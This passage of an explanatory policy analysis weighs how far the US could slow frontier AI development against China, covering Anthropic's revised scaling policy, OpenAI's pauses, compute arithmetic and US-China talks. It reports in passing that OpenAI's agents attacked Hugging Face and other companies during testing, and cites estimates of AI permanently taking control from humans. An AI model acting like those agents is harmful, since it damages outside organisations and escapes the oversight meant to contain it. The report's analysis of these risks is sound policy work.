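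Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was available by November, late enough that it could have been a response. But Anthropic had been releasing new models every few weeks and would presumably have built a successor to Fable 5.1 anyway. It would be better evidence if a rival changed its plans after the news, for example by launching a model earlier or renting more chips for training.

Rivals also had little time to react. OpenAI had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work, but the two-week pause was apparently over by the time the company disclosed it. The second pause became public in late September and ended within days. Rivals did not learn that it had ended until October 23, so for about a month they may have believed that OpenAI was still paused. OpenAI, at least, expected them to keep working. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said in August that there was an urgent need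 to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and OpenAI continued some of its work throughout. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, the pauses and the cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The new safeguards may cause a longer delay over time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, it could do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that activity as before. If all of its frontier research needed this monitoring, the loss would add up to 25 days of work after about five months. Competitors would see no gap to fill, because OpenAI would still be training and releasing models, only somewhat more slowly.

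### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required safeguards to be in place before a model reached certain levels of capability, and Anthropic said it would pause development if they were not ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones planned for later into recommendations for the whole industry.

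Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation.

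Anthropic's argument could hold even if its rivals built no extra models. Suppose Anthropic paused and every rival kept to its existing plans, so that the replacement rate was zero. The world would have fewer frontier models, but those with the weakest safeguards would make up a larger share of them. The world would be less safe overall, as Anthropic thinks it could be, only if Anthropic's absence from the frontier did more harm than the models it would have built. That depends mostly on how much influence a company gains from being at the frontier.

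Anthropic also had practical reasons. Anthropic (2026) admits that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but longer studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Companies may also be unable to achieve the strictest protection against theft without government help. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause.

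The original promise was weaker than many people had thought. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Readers still disagree about how firm such promises were meant to be. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, agrees that an earlier essay on these commitments focused on government action and escape clauses. But the essay also included a delay "if needed" in the general form of the commitments, and the commenter thinks it would be odd if that applied only when other companies delayed too.

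Critics reply that companies make replacement more likely when they assume it will happen. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to act, and that a published report on the risks will not have that effect. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would have broken.

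Whether the critics are right depends on what companies want. Take two companies, each of which values the outcomes as follows:

- Both pause: 4
- It continues and the other pauses: 3
- Both continue: 2
- It pauses and the other continues: 0

If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to it, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. It does better to pause if *p* is above two-thirds. An announcement that pausing alone is too risky for any company could lower both companies' estimates of *p* below two-thirds, and both would then continue even though they would rather both pause.

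But if continuing while the other paused were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better to continue whatever its rival did. Dropping the promise would then have sacrificed nothing, and only an enforceable rule could stop them. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Anthropic's call for regulation makes sense in either case, while the critics' reply works only if each company would rather pause when its rival does.

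Some evidence suggests that AI companies follow one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. But publishing a safety policy is much easier than stopping a training run, so this doesn't show that rivals would have joined a pause. Anthropic's decision also didn't stop OpenAI from pausing six months later, after OpenAI's own models had attacked other companies. By September, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down together.

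When Anthropic published the new policy, it argued that stopping alone would achieve little. Two days later, it refused the Pentagon's terms, giving up a customer that it knew could go elsewhere. The two decisions are compatible because Amodei's refusal was mainly about what Anthropic itself was willing to supply, whatever other companies did.

### Contracts, releases and training

An AI company that refuses a contract is easy to replace because the customer still has the money and the need, and competitors already have models to sell. In both military cases, the Pentagon found new suppliers within months, and in one case within a day. A refusal may still affect the terms competitors accept, as OpenAI's surveillance clause suggests, but the company can't expect the customer to go without a model.

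Customers can replace a cancelled release even more easily, since anyone waiting for GPT-6.1 could use Claude or Gemini the same day. But OpenAI had already built the model, so cancelling the release merely kept its capabilities from outside users. Competitors could undo that only by releasing an equally strong model.

These cases provide the least evidence about training, which matters most for the effect of a national slowdown. OpenAI's pauses were too short for anyone to replace the lost work, and OpenAI kept its chips. A longer pause could turn out differently. Anthropic's lease of xAI's data center shows that large amounts of computing power can move between American competitors. If the number of systems is proportional to the computing power companies use for training, the replacement rate equals the share of the paused company's training capacity that rivals take over for their own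 training. The rate would be near zero if the company left its chips idle, and 0.5 if it leased half of them to rivals for training.

If a slowdown covered every American developer, no other American company could use the spare chips for frontier training, and foreign developers could use them only if Washington allowed it. We can therefore learn very little about how quickly China could replace American training from how quickly OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

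## How far can the leading country slow before it loses the lead?

If the United States slowed every American developer and kept its export controls, few of their spare chips would reach China, but Chinese developers would still have time to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a limit on how much the US can slow. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

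But he writes, in a passage that Qian quotes, that any slowdown by democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This is a softer position than he took in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to object to AI legislation on the grounds that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down.

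### What the limit assumes about China

Amodei's limit is an amount of progress, so a country can use it up quickly or slowly. Suppose the US is seven months ahead and China keeps its present speed. If the US stops, the lead lasts seven months. If it continues at half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 14 months. Either way, the US has given up seven months of progress by the time China draws level.

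China's speed would probably change, though, because Chinese developers learn from American models. The last column below assumes that China would be 13 months behind without that help, and that learning from American models always closes half of that gap.

| American speed | Months until China draws level if its speed is fixed | Months if drafting closes half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 28 | 52 |
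| 50% | 14 | 26 |
| 0 | 7 | 13 |

With drafting, the US can give up 13 months of progress before it loses the lead, almost twice what Amodei's limit would allow. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, though it puts the present lead at four to eight months.

The difference matters because Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research. Seven months is too short, and thirteen would barely cover one year. AI Futures Project likewise expects a slowdown by the US alone to provide a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

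### The price of limiting compute

In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, the government restricts the inputs to building models, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by a proportionally smaller amount.

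IFP estimates that 16 times the compute is worth 13 months. That is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and halving American compute would use up about half of a seven-month lead. This is a rough calculation from IFP's estimate, not a forecast by IFP or ChinaTalk. It assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling adds the same amount of capability.

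| Share of compute still used to build models | Months lost | Lead left, out of seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10.8 | None; China is 3.8 months ahead |

The lead runs out when American companies use about 22% of their present compute. The quotas that AI Futures Project suggests for outside customers and safety research could push companies below that level. They leave 5% of a company's compute for improving capabilities, though the group assumes that the required safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. If a company had been spending half its compute on building models, dropping to an effective 10% would be a fivefold cut, to 20% of its earlier level, and would set the company back about 7.5 months.

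It is uncertain how much time the US would lose each time it halved its compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so each halving would lose between 3.6 and 7.2 months, and at the upper end a single halving would erase the whole lead. The more compute matters, the more the US loses by not using it, yet people who argue that the US can slow down without losing its lead often stress how much its compute matters.

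A US slowdown would also slow Chinese labs, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. If learning from those models closes half the gap that would otherwise separate the two countries, halving American compute would set the US back by about 3.2 months and China by about 1.6, so the US lead would shrink by only about 1.6 months. This calculation assumes that the US falls back once and then advances as fast as before. But companies also use compute to discover better methods, and if the cut slowed those discoveries, the US lead would keep shrinking.

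### The price of limiting automated research

How much progress a country loses by restricting AI's role in research depends on how much AI speeds research up, which nobody has measured well. The tools each country's researchers would have are easier to compare. AI Futures Project's rule would limit American researchers to AI that is at least nine months old. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a Chinese lab using its newest model would have AI roughly two months ahead of the best an American lab could legally use for research, though American labs could still run many more copies of their models.

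According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. American labs would still have research tools four or five months ahead of China's. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the top American labs from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But the country's lead depends on whichever American company is furthest ahead, and Google released four Gemini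 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The US therefore loses little of its lead if Anthropic waits alone, but if a law made every American company wait, the lead would shrink by the full length of the delay.

Amodei favors such a law, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US has a larger lead than Amodei allows for, especially if China would have to advance the frontier a long way by itself after catching up.

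### Holding models back from the public

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs delay releasing their models. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the real gap between the two countries and might even widen it. Suppose, as in its example, that Chinese labs gain about six months by learning from American models, and American labs hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese labs then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the countries may hardly change.

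Under the earlier assumptions about drafting, a release delay could widen the gap. If China would be 13 months behind without drafting, and drafting closes half the distance to the best American model it can use, the gap without a delay is 6.5 months. With a six-month delay, Chinese labs learn from models that are already six months old, and the gap grows to 9.5 months. But the public would see the gap between American and Chinese release dates shrink to 3.5 months, because American models would come out six months later. A government might therefore face pressure to abandon the delay even though it was working.

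Unless a model is stolen, delaying its release also prevents kinds of copying that are hard to stop once it is public. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese gray market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent this copying, particularly in programming, because customers can still see the code the model writes and many of the actions it takes. A Chinese lab can test that code and train on what works.

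Delaying public releases would lose American companies some revenue, though ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would not necessarily gain it. More seriously, companies would still have the new models internally just as early as before. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a longer wait before public release would not have prevented that. Release delays protect the lead better than ChinaTalk's other scenario, but they would not slow the growth in capabilities that worries Amodei.

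### Whether the US could outrun China after giving up some of its lead

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage is its compute rather than a lead of a few months, and that it would keep the compute advantage even if Chinese models caught up.

Parrack's argument starts from the fact that AI does more and more of the work in AI research. A lab with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, but it won't do research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that it would be about 1.9 times as fast if the labs had equally capable models. The US could therefore use up some of its lead on safety and security and afterward match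 China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute.

His figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed always rises with the square root of compute, which is an extrapolation from his single estimate, the American lab has these choices:

| Research compute compared with the Chinese lab | Share of the American lab's compute | Research speed compared with the Chinese lab |
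|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 29% | Equal |

The American lab could use 29% of its compute to keep pace with China and devote the other 71% to safety and security. Parrack also suggests using about twice as much compute on research as China does, which would let the US pull further ahead and still leave 43% for other things.

It isn't clear that compute works this way. If American labs had been doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown by almost a month every month. Instead it has averaged about seven months since 2023. Drafting may have hidden the difference, and AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, so the record doesn't refute Parrack's estimate. But his 1.9 is a prediction for when research is more automated, and nobody has yet observed a difference in speed that large.

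IFP's numbers also suggest that the move to 29% would use up most of the US lead. A 3.5-fold cut is 1.8 halvings, which would shorten the lead by 5.9 months, to about one month. That is compatible with Parrack's argument, since he expects the US to give up part of its lead first, but a one-month lead leaves little room for error.

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute in one project and the US could not. If the US has nine times as much compute as China, an American lab with a quarter of the US total would have 2.25 times as much as all of China. By the square-root rule, its research would still be about 1.5 times as fast as China's. A Chinese national project would therefore reduce the American advantage without ending it, as long as export controls keep the ratio near nine to one.

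Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the US could run about nine times as many copies. He calculates that if China used half its compute for research, the US could match that and still have 17 times as much compute left as China to deploy AI in the economy and the military. This assumes only one American lab matches the Chinese effort. If four labs each did, the ratio would be 14 to one.

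He adds that pacing might not slow progress at all, because a steadier pace could avoid some of the accidents that delayed OpenAI and led it to notify more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. This is plausible for a small slowdown, but fewer accidents would probably not offset giving up half of a company's research compute.

### Whether a few months could be decisive

A lead of a few months may matter much more once AI can do AI research by itself. Each model would help build a better one sooner, and the first country to reach that point could pull away before its rival caught up. If research became five times as fast, a slowdown that gave up a seven-month lead could give up the equivalent of almost three years of progress at today's rate.

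It is uncertain how close AI is to fully automating AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but also that AI can't yet build its own successor alone. Progress may not have sped up as much as code output. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated research, but think it is less clear how much this automation would speed up capability gains.

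Parrack answers that automation would favor the country with more compute, because it could run more AI researchers. That helps the US if the two countries reach full automation at about the same time, but less if the US has slowed so much that China gets there several months earlier.

AI Futures Project replies that a slowdown would also be most valuable during this period. In its example, AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to progress from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. Racing through that period would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from humans. Careful regulation could lower that chance to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. The group chose these numbers to illustrate its proposal and stresses how uncertain they are. If they are anywhere near right, a country that won the race at full speed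 would probably lose control of its AI.

Military power may also change more slowly than AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. It concedes that self-improving AI could be different, but notes that OpenAI had to reorganize how its engineers worked when it built a product entirely with AI-written code. This is a good reason to doubt that a seven-month lead would quickly give one country a dominant army. The argument applies less to cyberattacks, which AI agents can carry out without new equipment or years of reorganization.

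### Whether the US could speed up again in time

AI Futures Project thinks the US can slow down safely because it can speed up again if China is about to overtake it. American companies would still have their researchers and, under most proposals, their chips.

The US would need time to react. A training run takes perhaps three months, so if the US had stopped completely, China would gain another three months while the first new American model was in training. The US would therefore have to restart by the time it had used four months of a seven-month lead. If the US had only slowed to half speed, China would gain just 1.5 months during the training run, so the US could wait longer. A slowdown is easier to reverse than a full stop for this reason and because research teams stay together.

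The US would also have to know how far ahead it was. A Chinese company that kept its best model for internal use, as American companies do now, would look further behind than it was. Outsiders might not discover that China had caught up until months later. A plan to speed up at the last moment therefore depends on good intelligence about unreleased Chinese models, and it needs a larger reserve if that intelligence is poor.

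If China did overtake the US, American developers could study any models China released, and the compute advantage Parrack describes would help them catch up. At 1.9 times China's speed, they could regain three lost months in a little over three months. If compute gives the US a fixed head start rather than a higher speed, as IFP's arithmetic assumes, they could regain that head start by returning to full compute, but that would also take time.

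### What theft does to the lead

All of these calculations assume that China would need seven months to catch up with the US, but a spy who copied a model's weights could erase that lead overnight. Parrack calls a lead that China can steal "functionally illusory" and doubts that American labs can protect themselves against a foreign government without help. He sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give the labs time to improve their security. Opponents of a slowdown could argue instead that the risk of theft is a reason for the US to stay as far ahead as it can.

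AI Futures Project similarly argues that American companies could have a larger lead when it matters most if they slow down on capabilities and work as fast as possible on security. If they keep their present security and race to AI that surpasses humans, China might get the same capabilities right afterward. Anthropic added six weeks before training its next model partly to better protect that model's weights.

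Slowing down helps prevent theft only if companies spend the time on security. It also keeps a stolen model competitive for longer. While American companies are advancing quickly, a stolen model falls behind their newest one within months, but during a pause it would remain as good as anything they had. The thief would, however, get a weaker model than it could have stolen if the companies had kept racing.

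### When to use the lead

The more a country slows down now, the less it can slow down later without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks this matters because a month of delay helps more later, when models are more dangerous and better at safety research. Its members disagree about whether the US should already be slowing down aggressively. They are confident that it should do so by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Until then, they all support trying a moderate slowdown so that the government learns how to enforce a stronger one.

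A smaller lead could also make the race more dangerous, because a company with a rival close behind has less time to test its models. Supporters of pacing mostly answer that the US should widen its lead while it slows down. Amodei thinks this would make pacing safer and give the US more leverage for a future agreement, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Fist and colleagues recommend extending the lead to allow more time to manage risks. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the main task for democracies was to avoid wasting their advantage in compute.

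The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei wants the US to slow down and to increase its lead at the same time. These aims conflict less than they appear to, because the lead also depends on how fast China advances. By IFP's estimate, export controls that halved China's compute would add 3.25 months to the US lead. This would offset the effect of halving American compute, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would remain 16 to one.

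Stopping distillation may help less. If China would be 13 months behind on its own, ending all drafting would double the American lead from 6.5 to 13 months. But China would then no longer slow down when American companies did, so the US could still give up only 13 months of progress before China drew level. The US would have a larger lead until then, which is valuable in itself. If China could not match American speed on its own, as in the other model of drafting, less distillation would also allow a longer slowdown.

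### The charge that a slowdown is a gift to China

Critics of a slowdown often deny that the US can give up any of its lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins". If a small Chinese lead would settle the contest for good, a slowdown is hard to justify even if the US would probably stay ahead.

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* responds to an open letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for an international effort to slow down. The article calls such a slowdown "unilateral technological disarmament". It argues that nobody could inspect Chinese AI companies well enough to enforce an agreement, so in practice only the US would slow. It compares the letter to the Paris climate agreement, under which, it says, the US promised immediate cuts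 while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030.

This is a serious objection to a plan that depends on Chinese promises. It has less force against Parrack or ChinaTalk, who assume that China promises nothing and ask how much the US could slow anyway. The word "disarmament" also fits some slowdowns better than others. A country that cut its research compute by a quarter and lost 1.3 months of its lead would still have the best models and most of the world's chips, while a country that cut it by 90% would, by the same arithmetic, fall behind.

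The critics' case would be much stronger if export controls failed during a slowdown, a possibility that Parrack also raises. If China's compute doubled while US compute fell by half, the US would lose 6.5 months, nearly its whole lead. The US can probably halve its research compute and keep a substantial lead only while it prevents China from gaining much more compute.

### How far ahead is far enough

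Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade people to slow down. Several people in Washington told her that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the US comfortable with pacing, but nobody could tell her how large the lead had to be. Amodei also gives no number, saying only that he wants it to be "as large as possible". Qian concludes that fear of losing to China is a bigger obstacle than China's capabilities, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

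She argues that the fear persists because people can always find another area in which China seems strong. They may point to its researchers, electricity or data, or to how widely Chinese companies sell and use AI and release open models. She thinks they often mistake government ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

Qian concludes that electricity, data and talent wouldn't matter much to the outcome of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of its supply, and more power doesn't produce more advanced chips. The Chinese government collects a lot of data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms keep much of their content from outside companies. Labs in both countries therefore begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet. As for talent, DeepSeek had about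 a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

Officials' response to the evidence gives her argument some support. Published estimates of the gap were much larger in late November 2026 than in October, yet the American position on slowing down had hardly changed. Psychology is not the only reason, though. People who expect automated research to make a few months decisive have a reason to want a larger lead than people who expect steady progress, even if both accept the same benchmark results.

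A government could make the question easier to answer by deciding in advance what it wants the time for. If it wanted one extra year for safety research and up to three months in reserve to restart, it would need to be able to give up about 15 months of progress. That is more than the seven months Amodei's limit now allows, and slightly more than the 13 months drafting might allow. If it wanted three months to secure its labs and another three in reserve, the present lead would be enough.

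## Would other countries slow down in return?

A slowdown by one country reduces the total number of advanced AI systems most if its rivals decide to slow down too. If the United States and China both halved their output of notable models, for example, the replacement rate would be −0.6. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat just because they would have weaker American models to learn from. Whether their government would slow them further depends on what it wants and on whether it trusts the United States to stay slow.

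### When a slowdown can change the rival's choice

If the US and China are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in the game theory sense, the US can't persuade China to slow down by going first. Each cell below gives an outcome's value to the US, then to China.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the US slows, China gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by slowing. If the US races, China gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. China therefore races whatever the US does. The US has the same incentives, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 10 if they both slowed.

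A *stag hunt* is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, except that a country that races while the other slows gets 2 instead of 12.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

China now prefers to slow if the US slows, and to race if the US races. As with the two AI companies in the earlier example, the choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other side holds back. Slowing is worth 10*p* to China and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so China does better to slow if *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. The threshold is that low only because mutual restraint is worth 10 to China. If mutual restraint were worth 3, *p* would have to be above 50%.

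Anything that makes a slowdown easy to reverse lowers *p*. AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that American companies could speed up again at short notice, but that gives a Chinese official reason to doubt the slowdown will last.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the stag hunt numbers to describe a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, and call the race a "trust dilemma". People who want the US to race usually assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centers before the system was finished. The system would also have to improve very fast to outclass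 every other country's forces, and methods for controlling it would be least likely to keep up with such fast improvement. Even if control worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race is worth far less than mutual restraint.

They also explain why a government that accepts all this might still race. Suppose the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing then looks safer. Holding back would look safer if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%.

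*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But leaders act on the payoffs they believe in. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma, because it puts a very high value on racing while the other side slows. Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause would justify racing in a stag hunt as well.

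Chinese leaders may also regard a slowdown as lost growth, whatever the US does, if they expect AI to matter mainly for the economy. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes Chinese critics in the media, policy circles and science who doubt that AI will bring as much economic development as many expect. A government that shared those doubts would have less reason to race, but it would also have less fear of what a race might produce.

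The Center for American Progress suggests that China has reason to take the risk seriously, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It adds that the party probably worries more about a rushed American model than a Chinese one. If so, Beijing should welcome an American slowdown but would not necessarily join it, since the slowdown would reduce the danger that worries Beijing most even if China did not slow down.

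### How China reacted to the American debate

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, an article by Zhuang with Matt Sheehan (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is the most detailed account of Chinese opinion. In June and July 2026, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but the Chinese government did not comment.

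Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown along with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Within days, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the essay fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". State media accused Amodei of wanting to hold Chinese companies back and then use the American lead to write the world's safety rules. Zhuang finds that these attacks mostly concerned how Amodei and others talk about China and hardly addressed the pace of AI development.

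Outside the government, Chinese technology and policy experts were skeptical rather than hostile. Some questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response, but Zhuang stresses that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". These remarks to American researchers are weak evidence of what Beijing will do, but they suggest that some people in China would argue for following an American slowdown.

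In Global Times, Chinese experts argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that countries that find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no American company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking and called for coordination among major economies.

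Global Times is a nationalist state newspaper that chooses experts who support its line, and the experts in this article study trade and telecoms rather than AI safety. Ma's suspicion is still reasonable, because if both countries froze development today, the US would stay about seven months ahead. The US could test that suspicion by slowing down first. OpenAI had paused some of its training a month before the article appeared, so Ma was already wrong about a short pause by one company, though not about a lasting one.

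According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television set out two conditions before the September talks: that the US distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that it show its rules bind its own companies before asking China to accept any. A law that slowed American developers would largely meet the second condition, though Beijing could still refuse on other grounds.

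### What the US–China dialogue has produced

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

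On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

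Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced the most specific result so far, an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

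Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of military AI, but no written statement from their talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies free to build it as fast as they like.

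The dialogue has produced a promise to talk, an unfinished alert system and an unwritten rule for armies. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that the American lead makes cooperation harder because it is small enough for China to believe it can catch up. But he thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

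### Why new export controls weaken the offer

A country can slow down because it fears the technology, or because it wants its rivals to stop while it is ahead. Chinese officials can't observe American intentions directly, so they have to judge an American slowdown by what else the US does. In the reverse case, if China announced a slowdown while cutting off the rare earths that American industry needs, American officials would probably not see the slowdown as a friendly gesture.

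As a rough illustration, suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the US sincerely wants both countries to slow down. They think a sincere government would be six times as likely as an insincere one to slow down without also doing something that hurts China. Seeing such a slowdown would raise their estimate to 72%. If the slowdown came with tighter chip controls, which an insincere government would want anyway, a sincere government might be only 1.5 times as likely to act this way, and their estimate would rise to just 39%. In the version of the stag hunt where China needs more than 50% confidence, it would match a slowdown without new chip controls but not one with them.

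China's response in 2026 is consistent with this. Calls to slow down that did not mention China drew no official reply in the summer, while Amodei's combined proposal drew an attack within days. But Amodei's essay was also more prominent, and official silence in July does not mean Beijing would have agreed.

The US government then did something similar. The Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent said the same week that American labs had to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. The US was not offering a slowdown at the time, but the rule would have made a later offer harder to believe.

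Supporters of tighter controls reply that halving China's compute would lengthen the American lead by a little over three months and give the US more to bargain with. A joint slowdown could last much longer than that. If it would last three years, and tighter controls made it nine percentage points less likely, the expected time lost would equal the time the controls gained. The controls would still protect the US if China raced, so they remain attractive to anyone who thinks China will race regardless. The US could also keep its existing controls, offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, and avoid adding new ones while it waits for an answer.

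### Five cases of restraint offered first

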